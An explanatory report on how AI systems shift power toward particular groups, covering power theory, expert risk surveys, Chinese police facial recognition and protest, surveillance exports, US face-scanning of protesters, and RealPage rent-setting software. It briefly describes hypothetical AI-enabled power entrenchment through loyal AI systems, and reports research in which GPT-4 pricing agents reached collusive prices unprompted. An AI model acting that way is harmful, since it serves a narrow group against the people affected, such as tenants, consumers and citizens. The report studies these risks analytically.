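# AI systems that empower one group of people: real and hypothetical cases, and how they shift power

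## What it means for an AI system to give one group power

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer system that draws inferences from data, produces text or images, recommends decisions or takes actions on someone's behalf. These systems help people and organisations get more done, but the gains are rarely even. An employer, an army or a government may gain a good deal from a system while workers, rivals or citizens gain little or nothing, or end up worse off. Selective empowerment occurs when an AI system increases one group's power more than it increases the power of the groups that group deals with. This can happen when only a few people have the system, but also under broad access, where the system is available on similar terms to nearly everyone who could use it.

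How much this matters depends partly on what "power" means, which writers on AI often treat as obvious.

### Power to and power over

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, the governance researchers Stead and Hobbs (2026) adapt this to an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". The word "including" means that the definition also covers outcomes nobody resists. Under this definition, a laboratory that finds a cure nobody opposed has gained power, as has a government that breaks a strike.

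Those two gains reflect a basic distinction in *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) between "power to" and "power over". "Power to" is a person's or group's ability to get things done. "Power over" is the ability to shape other people's options, interests or beliefs, even against their will. In Lazar's example, Alice wants company secrets from Bob, who works for a competitor. Breaking his arm would harm his interests directly, while threatening to break it would remove his option of keeping quiet safely. She could also influence his beliefs and desires by showing him evidence that disclosure would benefit society.

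Automated systems can exercise power through each of these channels. Governments use AI to help allocate housing, welfare and visas, and courts use it in decisions on detention before trial, so the people who run those systems directly affect others' interests. A lender whose software disables a leased car after one missed payment changes the borrower's options. Search engines and recommender systems (software that picks what each user of a platform sees) influence people's beliefs.

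Lazar measures power over others along three dimensions. Degree is the size and reliability of the effect on a person. Scope is how much of that person's life and choices the power can affect. Concentration concerns how many people one actor can affect. Even a tiny effect on each person can matter if it reaches many people. Someone able to move each voter by a fraction of a per cent could decide an election in an evenly divided country. Lazar argues that AI raises all three, citing COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The chief executive of the company behind COMPAS can influence bail decisions across several American jurisdictions by choosing one definition of fairness over another, whereas an individual could previously do so only through legislatures and courts.

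"Power to" and "power over" need different justifications. On Lazar's account, more "power to" is generally welcome as long as people do not use it to do harm and the gains are shared fairly. "Power over" is open to objection even when the powerful use it well, because it limits freedom, creates unequal relationships and takes shared decisions away from the people they affect. Whether it is justified therefore depends not only on its results but also on whether the powerful followed a proper procedure and had the authority to decide.

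In practice, the power to do things and power over other people often overlap. A supermarket with better sales forecasts has more power to stock its shelves, and if a farmer has no other buyer, the same forecasts also give the supermarket more power over the farmer. Lazar holds that only agents can have power over others, so a worker whose wage falls because hundreds of firms separately automate has lost something, but perhaps no particular agent has gained power over that worker.

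### Three kinds of shift

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models respond to requests for help with three kinds of change in power. In self-empowerment, a group gains power and nobody loses any. In disempowerment, a group loses power and nobody gains any. In power grabbing, one group gains power by taking it from another.

Political theorists have long argued over whether all three kinds of shift exist. If power means getting one's way against a rival, every gain on one side is a loss on the other, and taking is the only possible shift. This zero-sum view fits a war or an election, but it fits a vaccine or an irrigation scheme poorly because both let many people do more at once. Everyone's power to do things can grow together, although any increase in power over a particular person leaves that person more exposed.

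An AI system can disempower some people without benefiting anyone else. For example, an agency could buy a faulty system for screening benefit claims, wrongly cut off thousands of people, and then spend all its expected savings on appeals.

### How a system comes to favour one group

The most visible way an AI system can give one group power is through exclusive access, where only that group can use the system or its strongest version. Stead and Hobbs describe several ways this could happen. A country or laboratory might build up a lead over years. A laboratory might pull ahead quickly if its AI systems began to improve their own successors. Or someone might gain control suddenly by hacking a system, seizing it by law or force, or building into it a loyalty to particular people.

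Complementary resources are the money, data, computing power, skill or legal authority that make the same AI system more useful to some users than to others. Stead and Hobbs give the example of a government that combines AI with its security apparatus to repress its citizens. A citizen with the same model could not do this without a police force to direct. In everyday use, according to *AI Literacy* (2026), income determines who can pay for better models, technical training determines who can adapt a model to specialised data, and geography adds a further inequality.

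Computing power is the most unevenly distributed of these resources. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia accounted for 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Ordinary users are limited by what they can pay. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) is about AI agents, systems that take actions for someone with little step-by-step direction. Running an agent costs more as its tasks get more complex, so two people with the same agent may be able to afford very different amounts of work from it.

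The remaining route is control of a system that others depend on. A provider can change its prices, its data-sharing terms, the rules for outside software that connects to its model, and the model itself, while its customers may have little say over updates. Lazar gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when contact-tracing apps could work properly on most phones only through a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple developed. The two companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not support the work of human contact tracers. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance, but objects that the companies made the decision when public health authorities in democracies had a better claim to make it. The example is more about phones than AI, but an AI company is in much the same position with the businesses that build on its model.

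Opening an AI system to everyone ends exclusive access but leaves the other two routes to power open. It does not give people chips, data, lawyers or powers of arrest, and the provider can still change the terms at short notice. Talk of "democratising" AI tends to obscure this. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) points out that the word usually refers to wide use, without control or co-design by the communities concerned.

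Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, gives users more control than opening a service does, because anyone who downloads the weights can run and alter the model. The developer cannot withdraw or edit copies on other people's machines, so it loses much of its hold over the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the case that openness lowers barriers to entry and lets more people take part in developing and governing AI. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites studies of open-model platforms where three complementary resources, computing power, data and expertise, still sort users into a hierarchy.

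The remaining gap could narrow for two reasons. First, if each extra dollar spent on training buys less improvement than the last, models built on small budgets could come close to the best ones, as *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) predicts. That would weaken the advantage of a big computing budget, but not the advantages of private data or legal authority. Second, a system can sometimes supply what the weaker side lacked. Lazar sees this as a promise of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which might give people who cannot afford a professional's advice something like it. Whether a widely available system narrows the gap therefore depends largely on whether it replaces the stronger side's old advantage or multiplies it.

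### A worked example

Suppose two groups, A and B, split an income of 100 evenly. A group's absolute position is the amount it has, and its relative position is how that amount compares with the other group's.

| Case | A | B | Total | B's share | Result for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% | |
| Productive tool for both | 60 | 60 | 120 | 50% | Absolute gain, relative position unchanged |
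| Productive tool for A only | 60 | 50 | 110 | 45.5% | Absolute position unchanged, relative loss |
| Bargaining tool for A only | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40% | Absolute and relative loss |
| Faulty tool that harms B | 50 | 40 | 90 | 44.4% | Absolute and relative loss |

The tool that makes group A more productive takes nothing from group B, but B can still end up worse off, depending on what the groups do with their money. If they spend it on bread, B eats as well as before. But if they bid for the same plot of land, A can now outbid B every time, so B loses the land in the second year even though it lost nothing in the first. Any claim that nobody loses therefore needs to specify the period it covers.

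A ends up with 60 whether its tool makes goods or only helps A bargain harder. A's accounts alone don't show which happened, so users' reports of success with a system are poor evidence of its effect on everyone else.

The effect of broad access also depends on the tool. If B gets the productive tool as well, both groups reach 60, but if B gets an equally good bargaining tool, the split returns to 50 and 50, minus the cost of the tools. If each side pays 5, both end up with 45, which is less than they had when neither had a tool.

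Sharing a productive tool can make a group richer but reduce its share of wealth if the other group has better complementary resources. Suppose both groups get the tool, but A has better data and reaches 75 while B reaches 55. B would have had only 50 if A had kept the tool to itself, but its share would have been 45.5% instead of 42.3%. People who care about living standards will prefer sharing the tool, while those who worry about one group being able to outbid, outspend or outlobby the other have a reason to hesitate.

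Income is a crude measure of power, and the table cannot show whether A can now tell B what to do. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to track the power that the main groups with a stake in AI have over one another: technology companies, governments, universities and civil society. The index would describe each pair of groups separately. For a technology company and a university, it would cover the company's resources, such as money and computing power, and how the company uses them, such as by hiring researchers or paying for their work. It would also cover which of the university's behaviours the company can affect, how much it changes the probability of each, and what each side gives up when the company exerts its influence and the university complies.

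The team, which includes Lazar, warns against reducing all this to one number. It does not treat equal power as the goal, since governments ought to have more say over regulation than companies do. The index is only a design for now. The team suggests that a panel of experts should choose the indicators, and it reports no measurements.

### When a shift becomes a catastrophic risk

Power concentration, in which fewer people or organisations hold a growing share of power, is common and often reversible. Stead and Hobbs reserve the term "extreme AI-driven power concentration" for scenarios that meet three conditions together:

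- **Acquisition:** AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire great economic, political or military power, or power over what people know and believe.
- **Disempowerment:** the actor uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people.
- **Entrenchment:** the new order reinforces itself, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Group A's bargaining tool meets none of these in full. Group B has lost a fifth of its income, but it can still organise, go to court, vote for a change in the law or buy a tool of its own.

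The scenario differs from familiar injustice mainly in how entrenched the group's power could become. Repressive regimes and severe inequality already disempower vast numbers of people, as Stead and Hobbs acknowledge, but past rulers were vulnerable. They needed generals and officials who might turn on them, and workers and soldiers who could refuse to cooperate. Foreign rivals could overtake them, and eventually they died and values changed. Stead and Hobbs describe how AI could remove each of these limits. Loyal AI systems could replace the officials, automation could make workers and soldiers unnecessary, a self-reinforcing technical lead could keep rivals behind, and values built into AI systems could outlast the people who chose them. A society that cannot function without a system also cannot easily turn against whoever runs it.

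This sets a demanding but sensible standard of proof. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. One weakness of the framework is that Stead and Hobbs give no threshold for "severely". They also do not estimate how likely any of this is.

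The closest thing to an estimate of likelihood is an expert survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three rounds from September to November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and may revise their answers. Power centralisation ranked fourth by mean severity, at 3.47 out of 5, but the three risks above it all scored 3.49, so its exact rank matters little. When the experts each picked the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

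The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation by 2030 at 18% if governments and companies carry on as they are (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%), and at 11% with pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures. Participants rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, and 80 of the 272 claimed expertise in this one. Saeri and colleagues caution that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than practised forecasters do.

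The 18% also covers much more than Stead and Hobbs's scenario. The survey's definition of power centralisation included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and its catastrophic level began at a million deaths, losses of $100 billion, or harms to society on a comparable scale. Authoritarian lock-in could reach that level, but so could a very large financial loss that left every government and court in place.

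## Facial recognition and protest in China

Facial recognition software compares a picture of a face with a collection of labelled pictures and returns the most likely matches. Police forces use it to look for suspects and missing people, but they can also use it to find out who went to a demonstration. A team of economists has tried to measure whether this reduces protest in China. Estimates of this kind are unusual in debates about AI and political control.

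### From a camera to a name

Cameras record faces in a street or station. Software converts each face into a list of numbers describing its features and compares it with the lists for faces in a database, such as a register of identity cards. When two lists are similar enough, the software reports a match and gives the police a name. They can then look up the government's other records on that person. ADF, a magazine of the US military's Africa Command, describes systems that check footage against identity registers, driver's licences and telephone records.

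Once the police know a protester's name, they can arrest that person after the protest, watch them before the next one or warn them not to attend it. People who expect the police to identify them may stay at home, so the police may not need to do any of this.

Protesters used to have some safety in a crowd because the police could not identify everyone. Facial recognition lets the police identify each additional person with little extra effort. Most of the benefit goes to the state because it has the street cameras, identity register and power of arrest to make use of the technology. The law can add to the state's advantage. Laursen points out in *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation* that China's newer rules on facial recognition still let security forces identify people without permission.

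### Police purchases after unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of unrest with government purchasing records. The researchers found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 in GDELT, a database of events extracted from news articles around the world. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those that went to China's 7,837 facial recognition firms. Police and other public security agencies had issued 28,023 of these contracts. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people.

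The team then followed each prefecture, an administrative area below a province, over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had been only slightly higher before the unrest, and the link faded in later quarters, which suggests officials were reacting to events. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras, which supply the pictures the software needs.

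Timing alone cannot rule out a common cause. A factory closure, for example, might both bring people onto the streets and change the police budget. The team therefore looked for unrest driven by the weather, which is more or less random and affects how easily people can gather and police can mobilise. They used a statistical procedure to pick the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations. Weather mattered mainly on days with unrest elsewhere in China, when people already had some reason to protest. Because a thunderstorm by itself gives police no obvious reason to order facial recognition, if purchases rise after weather-driven unrest, the unrest is probably the cause.

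Purchases did rise, and the estimated effect grew to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. The direction of this effect is more certain than its size, because the procedure splits the data at random and the main estimates come from a single set of splits. When Beraja and colleagues repeated the procedure with 100 different random starting points, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the simple estimate of 0.20.

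### Whether the purchases reduce unrest

It is harder to tell whether facial recognition then works. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so the places with the most of it could also have the most protest, even if it is effective. Beraja and colleagues got around this by asking whether the same protest-friendly weather led to less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition. Leaving out the control terms, their basic estimate is:

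Unrest = 0.918 × W − 0.227 × (W × A) − 0.008 × A

Here W measures how favourable the weather is to unrest and A is the prefecture's stock of earlier police purchases, both in standard deviations from the average. In a prefecture with an average stock (A = 0), a one-unit rise in W raises unrest by 0.918 standard deviations. If the stock is one standard deviation above average (A = 1), the same rise in W raises unrest by 0.691, about a quarter less.

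The team ran the same test with other things in place of A:

| What A measures | Effect of weather when A is average | Change when A is one unit higher | Standard error of the change | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | 0.918 | −0.227 | 0.115 | 25% |
| Police facial recognition combined with cameras | 0.911 | −0.569 | 0.228 | 62% |
| AI bought by agencies other than the police | 0.938 | −0.044 | 0.030 | 5%, not statistically significant |
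| Unrest in the previous quarter | 0.977 | −0.011 | 0.019 | 1%, not statistically significant |

Cameras without facial recognition had no detectable effect, but cameras and facial recognition together had a much larger effect than facial recognition alone. The paper's text puts the combined reduction at half, although the coefficients imply somewhat more.

The non-police purchases serve as a placebo test. AI bought by public banks, hospitals and schools did not seem to reduce unrest. This counts against the possibility that well-run local governments buy more AI of every kind and have calmer streets for other reasons. The result for past unrest similarly counts against the idea that prefectures with a history of protest had simply become more repressive in other ways.

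These tests make a causal effect more plausible but do not prove it, because although the weather was random, the police chose where to buy facial recognition. The main estimate is also imprecise. It narrowly misses the 5% threshold for statistical significance in the basic version, but meets it with more controls. The gap between the police and non-police estimates is only about one and a half times its standard error, on the rough assumption that the two estimates are independent.

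The one-quarter reduction applies only to the extra unrest that comes with favourable weather, not to all protest. In average weather, only the −0.008 term remains in the equation, so a prefecture with a large stock of facial recognition had almost as much unrest as one with an average stock.

### Police hiring

A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs. Beraja and colleagues interpret this to mean that the software replaced patrols but created work for people who analyse its output. The drop in hiring is modest and statistically significant only at the 10% level. A prefecture one standard deviation above average in AI contracts hired roughly six fewer officers a year, compared with an average of 59.

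Even a modest drop slightly reduces a ruler's dependence on people who might refuse orders. But the state still needed people to read the matches and make arrests, so it was far from replacing soldiers and officials with AI, as in hypothetical AI coups.

### The feedback loop

The government's purchases also helped the firms that sold to it. Beraja and colleagues studied firms whose first government contract came from a public security agency in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. They call these contracts politically motivated, although they infer the motive from the timing. Within two years, the firms produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of the ten were for commercial customers, such as shops.

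One likely reason a police contract would help a firm write software for shops is that it gives the firm access to large quantities of government video and images, and the firm can use what it learns from them in other products. Contracts from non-police agencies in the same places had a smaller effect on output. In most versions of this comparison, the police contracts led to six to ten more products than the non-police ones, but in one version that controls for firm and contract size, the difference falls to four and is no longer statistically significant.

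The firms also became about three times as likely to begin exporting, an increase of 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points. The base was very low, as only about 1% of the firms with politically motivated contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021.

Unrest thus leads to police purchases, which fund better software that the police can use against later unrest. The team measured the political and commercial halves of this loop separately. It did not test whether the additional software made the police more effective, so it is unknown how strongly the loop reinforces itself.

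### How far the result reaches

All the evidence on unrest comes from news reports, and the Chinese state controls the country's media. If the prefectures that bought facial recognition also became better at keeping protests out of the news, reported unrest would fall even if real unrest did not. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity, and similar event counts in other sources such as Radio Free Asia. These checks make censorship a less likely explanation, but protests that nobody reported would still be missing from the data.

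The data are also very uneven. The average prefecture had 2.4 events per quarter, with a standard deviation of 18.5, so a few prefectures with many events must account for much of the variation.

In MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja says the findings suggest that the technology is "effective in chilling unrest". "Chilling" implies that people stayed at home out of fear. That is plausible, but police may instead have detained the organisers, and the study has no data on arrests or on people's reasons for not protesting.

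The study covers one country with a strong security apparatus, and its data end in 2020. The team claims that facial recognition contributes to the state's coercive power and that political control contributes to AI innovation, and the evidence supports both claims reasonably well. The team does not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI innovation.

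### Exports

Other governments could gain the same kind of power by buying China's system instead of developing their own. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

China and the United States differed more in who bought from them. Compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, China's surveillance AI was 22 percentage points more likely to go to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports did not show this pattern. Mature democracies still accounted for about half of China's deals.

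Of the 23 American companies in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google had each restricted some sales to limit surveillance, starting with Microsoft in 2018. The pattern is similar in deals from before 2018, so these restrictions do not explain it. Anthropic later set limits on surveillance too, in its dispute with the US military.

A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest also made autocracies and weak democracies 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in the same year. Beraja and colleagues found no such response among mature democracies, or in imports from the United States.

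The political consequences are less certain. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported more than the median amount of Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less, a difference of four countries. Governments facing unrest also bought more Chinese weapons and held worse elections, and the team thinks a decision to tighten control may explain both the AI imports and the decline in election quality.

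In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, published a study by the African Digital Rights Network of "smart city" surveillance in 11 African countries. According to Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), the governments had spent at least $2 billion on facial recognition and car tracking. The true total is higher, because much of the spending is secret, and there were no figures for two of the countries and only incomplete accounts for the other nine. Nigeria alone spent over $470 million, according to Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026).

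Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries, the South China Morning Post reported. The governments had bought the systems in the name of public safety but, according to the researchers, frequently used them against opposition politicians, peaceful dissidents and human rights activists. None of the 11 offers citizens adequate redress when the technology makes a mistake, according to ADF. These findings establish that governments have the systems and misuse them, but do not measure how much protest has fallen as a result. A government with thousands of cameras may still lack the accurate registers or trained staff needed to make a match useful.

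### Use in democracies

The trade data are weak evidence that mature democracies do not turn to facial recognition when people protest, because a country with its own technology does not need to import it. In the United States, federal agents have used facial recognition on protesters.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and other agencies use a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent photographs someone, and the app looks for a match in government records, including pictures taken as people enter and leave the country. NPR (2025), citing a government document, reported that the app can return a name, date of birth and possible citizenship status. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that the databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images and that agents had used the system while detaining American protesters.

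In June 2026 the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, acknowledged at a congressional hearing that the department had used facial recognition on protesters and identified people at protests in Oregon. NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) describes people who watched immigration officers at work and found that the officers often knew their names and addresses. Privacy experts told NPR that wider use by local police could discourage people from protesting. The Chinese results give this concern some support, but nobody quoted in the article had measured such an effect in the United States.

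ICE denies keeping a database of protesters (NPR, *ICE denies having a protester database*, 2026). Such a database would preserve a record of who had protested. But agents do not need one to identify the people in front of them, because the government already holds so many photos of people's faces for other purposes.

### Citizens identifying officials

People can also use face search to identify government officials. Many ICE agents wear masks, and in 2025 Dominick Skinner, an Irish activist living in the Netherlands, began using AI to identify them. Skinner told Politico that his group could reveal a masked agent's face if at least 35% of it was visible, and estimated that the group had publicly identified at least 20 masked officials. Their names appear on a website called ICE List.

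Accounts of the project can overstate how much the AI achieved. Ara, a Catalan newspaper, credits Skinner with using AI to expose a hundred agents. Politico reports a similar total for the whole list, which includes office staff, and a much lower number for the masked agents. By September 2025 the list had passed 200 names, but Biometric Update attributes its rapid growth to thousands of daily tips, many from anonymous sources or insiders.

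The method could also lead to a public accusation against the wrong person. Techdirt's *Activists Are Using AI To ‘Identify’ ICE Officers* argues that software cannot accurately determine a whole face from 35% of it. The software guesses what is behind the mask, and a search based on that guess could lead to a stranger who resembles it.

Even a correct match gives activists much less power than it gives the police. Activists have no national register to search and cannot detain anyone, so they depend on publishing what they find and on employers, courts or voters caring about it. Publicity does have some effect. The Department of Homeland Security issued a statement against the site, and members of Congress discussed it. An aide to Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, said Peters had serious concerns about facial recognition, whether police or outside groups used it. Peters co-sponsored a bill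 that would require ICE officials to identify themselves clearly, which would let the public hold them to account without guessing who is behind a mask.

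## Rent-setting software, landlords and tenants

RealPage, a software company in Texas, sells programs that recommend how much rent to charge for each flat. Its customers include many landlords who would otherwise compete with one another. Tenants, the US government and several states have accused the company of helping landlords raise rents together, which RealPage denies. The largest cases have ended in settlements, without a ruling on who was right.

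Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, estimate that the programs cover about 4.2 million homes. That is a tenth of all rented homes in American metropolitan areas, but the share is over 30% in buildings with 20 or more flats.

### How the software recommends a rent

The most detailed public account is the amended complaint in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). It contains allegations, not findings, though many quote RealPage's own documents and staff. RealPage has sold three programs: YieldStar; its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), launched in 2020; and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which it bought from a competitor in 2017.

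Landlords who use YieldStar or AIRM send RealPage private data every night. The data include the rent each tenant pays after discounts, the length of each lease, and the number of people who have visited or applied. Anyone can look up advertised rents, but not these figures or the rents tenants pay when they renew. RealPage also collects data through its other products, some of it from landlords who do not use its pricing software. In all, it can draw on leases for more than 16 million homes.

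The two programs then work out a rent in five steps:

1. They choose a building's peers, which are usually nearby buildings with similar flats and similar rents.
2. They find the lowest and highest rents those peers actually receive. They never recommend less than the lowest, but may recommend more than the highest.
3. They forecast how many leases the building should be signing, and suggest a change if it is signing too many or too few. Even if it is on target, they suggest an increase when the peers' rents go up.
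4. They estimate how many leases the building would gain or lose at each possible rent, partly from competitors' leases, and use this to decide how large the change should be.
5. Once the manager has set a rent for each type of flat, they adjust it for individual flats. A lease that would end when many others do costs more, so that the landlord never has too many empty flats at once.

The landlord gets a new recommendation for every type of flat each morning.

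Only part of this is machine learning. RealPage trains AIRM on millions of past leases and applications to learn how supply and demand respond to prices, and retrains it three or four times a year. The resulting numbers feed into recommendations for clients across the country, so competing landlords react to the market in similar ways. The complaint describes no such training for YieldStar, and RealPage told investors that YieldStar used statistical forecasts. LRO was simpler still, and most of its users entered competitors' rents by hand each week. The minimum in step 2 is an ordinary rule that doesn't use machine learning.

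### The pressure to accept

Landlords can reject the software's rent recommendations, but the Department of Justice alleges that RealPage made doing so tedious. A manager could accept many recommendations at once, but had to reject them one by one and give a business reason each time. A RealPage adviser reviewed the reasons and could take a disagreement to the manager's boss.

Landlords could also let the software accept its own recommendations, with default limits on rent changes of 3% a day and 8% a week. RealPage told its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to turn this feature on with a limit of zero, so that the advisers would later only have to argue for a higher limit.

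From 2017 to mid-2023, landlords set rents for new leases within 1% of the software's recommendation 40–50% of the time, well below the 80–90% acceptance rate given in press reports. More than 85% of rents were within 5%, but a landlord who ignored a recommended 3% increase and kept the previous day's rent would also fall within that range.

### Why coordination pays

Suppose a landlord has 100 flats, all let at $2,000 a month, and is thinking of raising the rent by 5%.

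| What happens | Rent | Tenants | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody raises the rent | $2,000 | 100 | $200,000 |
| This landlord raises it alone | $2,100 | 92 | $193,200 |
| Rival landlords raise theirs too | $2,100 | 98 | $205,800 |

The rent increase is profitable only if no more than four tenants leave. A landlord who raises the rent alone loses eight, because tenants can find something cheaper nearby. If rival landlords raise their rents too, only two leave. So each landlord wants to raise the rent only if the others do. A RealPage executive said that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other". Employers who share pay-setting software could gain at workers' expense in the same way.

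The tenants lose more than the landlord gains. The 98 who stay pay $9,800 more in total, but the landlord gains only $5,800 because two flats are empty.

Real tenants are more sensitive to rent than these invented ones. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that a building typically loses about 3% of its tenants if it alone raises rent by 1%, but only 1.3% if all the large apartment buildings in their data do the same. At the 1.3% rate, a joint increase of 5% would slightly reduce revenue, so landlords would profit only if empty flats saved them more than that in running costs. But landlords still have a reason to coordinate, because each loses fewer tenants when the others raise rents too.

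### Faster pricing or coordination

Landlords have another explanation for why the software makes them money. *The Myth Of Computerized Price Fixing In Rental Housing*, from the apartment industry group AAMD, argues that the programs replace trial and error, raising rents when flats are going quickly and lowering them when flats stand empty.

Calder-Wang and Kim tested both explanations with yearly rents and occupancy for 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas, from 2005 to 2019. They relied on old surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used pricing software and when they started.

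They first compared buildings that used the software with similar buildings that never adopted it. Rents at the buildings using it were about 3.7% lower in 2009, during the recession, and about 2.7% higher in 2015, during the recovery. This is good evidence that the software helps landlords respond to demand, and it fits poorly with the government's allegation that YieldStar and AIRM resist cutting rents in weak markets.

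But landlords might be coordinating as well. Under both explanations, users of the software would have higher rents and more empty flats than other landlords during a boom, so the team looked at what happens as more buildings in a neighbourhood adopt the same program. If the software only helps landlords adjust rents faster, users' rents and occupancy should move in the same direction. If it also helps them coordinate, rents should rise while occupancy falls.

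The estimates imply that buildings using YieldStar would have rents about 4% higher and occupancy 4 percentage points lower in a neighbourhood where every building used it than in one where almost none did. For LRO, the figures were about 7% and 5.6 points. Faster pricing alone cannot produce this combination of higher rents and lower occupancy, but rising costs could, if they happened to hit the neighbourhoods where more buildings used the software.

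To account for costs, the team modelled how tenants choose homes in ten cities. They used the model to work out what landlords' costs must have been if each landlord was maximising its own profit, or if users of the same program were maximising their joint profit. They then checked which set of costs behaved more as real costs should. For 2009 to 2017, the assumption of joint profit maximisation fitted better for users of both YieldStar and LRO. The team found no significant sign of coordination between the two groups. For 2018 and 2019, after RealPage had bought LRO, the test could not clearly distinguish full coordination among all the users from competition.

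The team estimates that in 2019 coordination added an average of $25 a month, or 1.4%, to rents charged by landlords using the software. Across 4.2 million homes, that comes to about $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives $1.5 billion.

A PYMNTS article, drawing on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, suggests why the effect is so small. When most buildings are nearly full, tenants who leave one have few other places to go. In the example above, the landlord acting alone might then lose three tenants instead of eight, and would not need its rivals' help.

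### The White House estimate

*The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), by President Biden's White House Council of Economic Advisers, gives a much larger estimate of $70 a month for each home, or 4% of the rent, totaling $3.8 billion in 2023. The council assumed that landlords were coordinating and calculated what this would cost, so its estimate is not further evidence that they were.

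The estimate is also rough. According to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024), the council's economists took their figures for tenants' sensitivity to rent from a 2024 draft by Calder-Wang and Kim, who have since revised them. For a city where landlords use one program for a quarter of flats, the council's formula gives an effect of 4.6% with the old figures and 8.2% with the new ones. RealPage complained that the council had never contacted it, according to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024).

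Neither estimate includes landlords who don't use the software, though they may raise their rents when landlords who use it do. Both teams therefore think the total cost to tenants is higher than their estimates.

### What could produce the coordination

Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithms. By "coordination" they mean only that rents look as if landlords were maximising their joint profit. This could happen by accident, for example if a program underestimates how readily tenants leave and so recommends rents that are too high.

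Landlords could also have coordinated by talking to one another. The complaint alleges that they phoned and emailed one another about rents, and discussed planned increases at RealPage's user meetings. RealPage held separate meetings for users of LRO and users of its other two programs, so these discussions could also produce coordination within each group but not between them. But most of the meetings described in the complaint took place from 2020 onwards, after the study's data end.

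The result for LRO is the most puzzling because its users appear to have coordinated at least as much as YieldStar's, even though LRO did not depend on a shared pool of private data. Either landlords can coordinate without such a pool, or the test is measuring something other than coordination. The study covers only the period before AIRM came out, so it provides little evidence on whether machine learning made a difference.

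Sharing private data could raise rents even without coordination, because landlords know more. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) propose a way to distinguish the effect of shared information from that of coordination. They look for rents too high for better information to explain unless landlords were also punishing anyone who undercut the rest.

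### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Algorithmic collusion can also occur when each seller uses its own program and nobody instructs the programs to cooperate. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020), simple programs that learned by trial and error settled on prices above the competitive level. The programs sustained these prices by responding to a price cut with cuts of their own, then gradually returning to high prices.

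Language models can also reach high prices without being told to collude. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found this when they had pricing agents built on GPT-4 compete in simulated markets. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions greatly affected how high the prices went.

Evidence from real markets is much scarcer. Calder-Wang and Kim know of only one earlier field study, by Assad and colleagues (2024), on German petrol stations. Prices rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms in places with two competitors, but not where a station had no competitor. Some economists doubt that programs could learn to collude in messier markets. If they can, it would be a problem for American antitrust law, which mainly forbids agreements between competitors, because the programs would be colluding without an agreement.

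### The legal response

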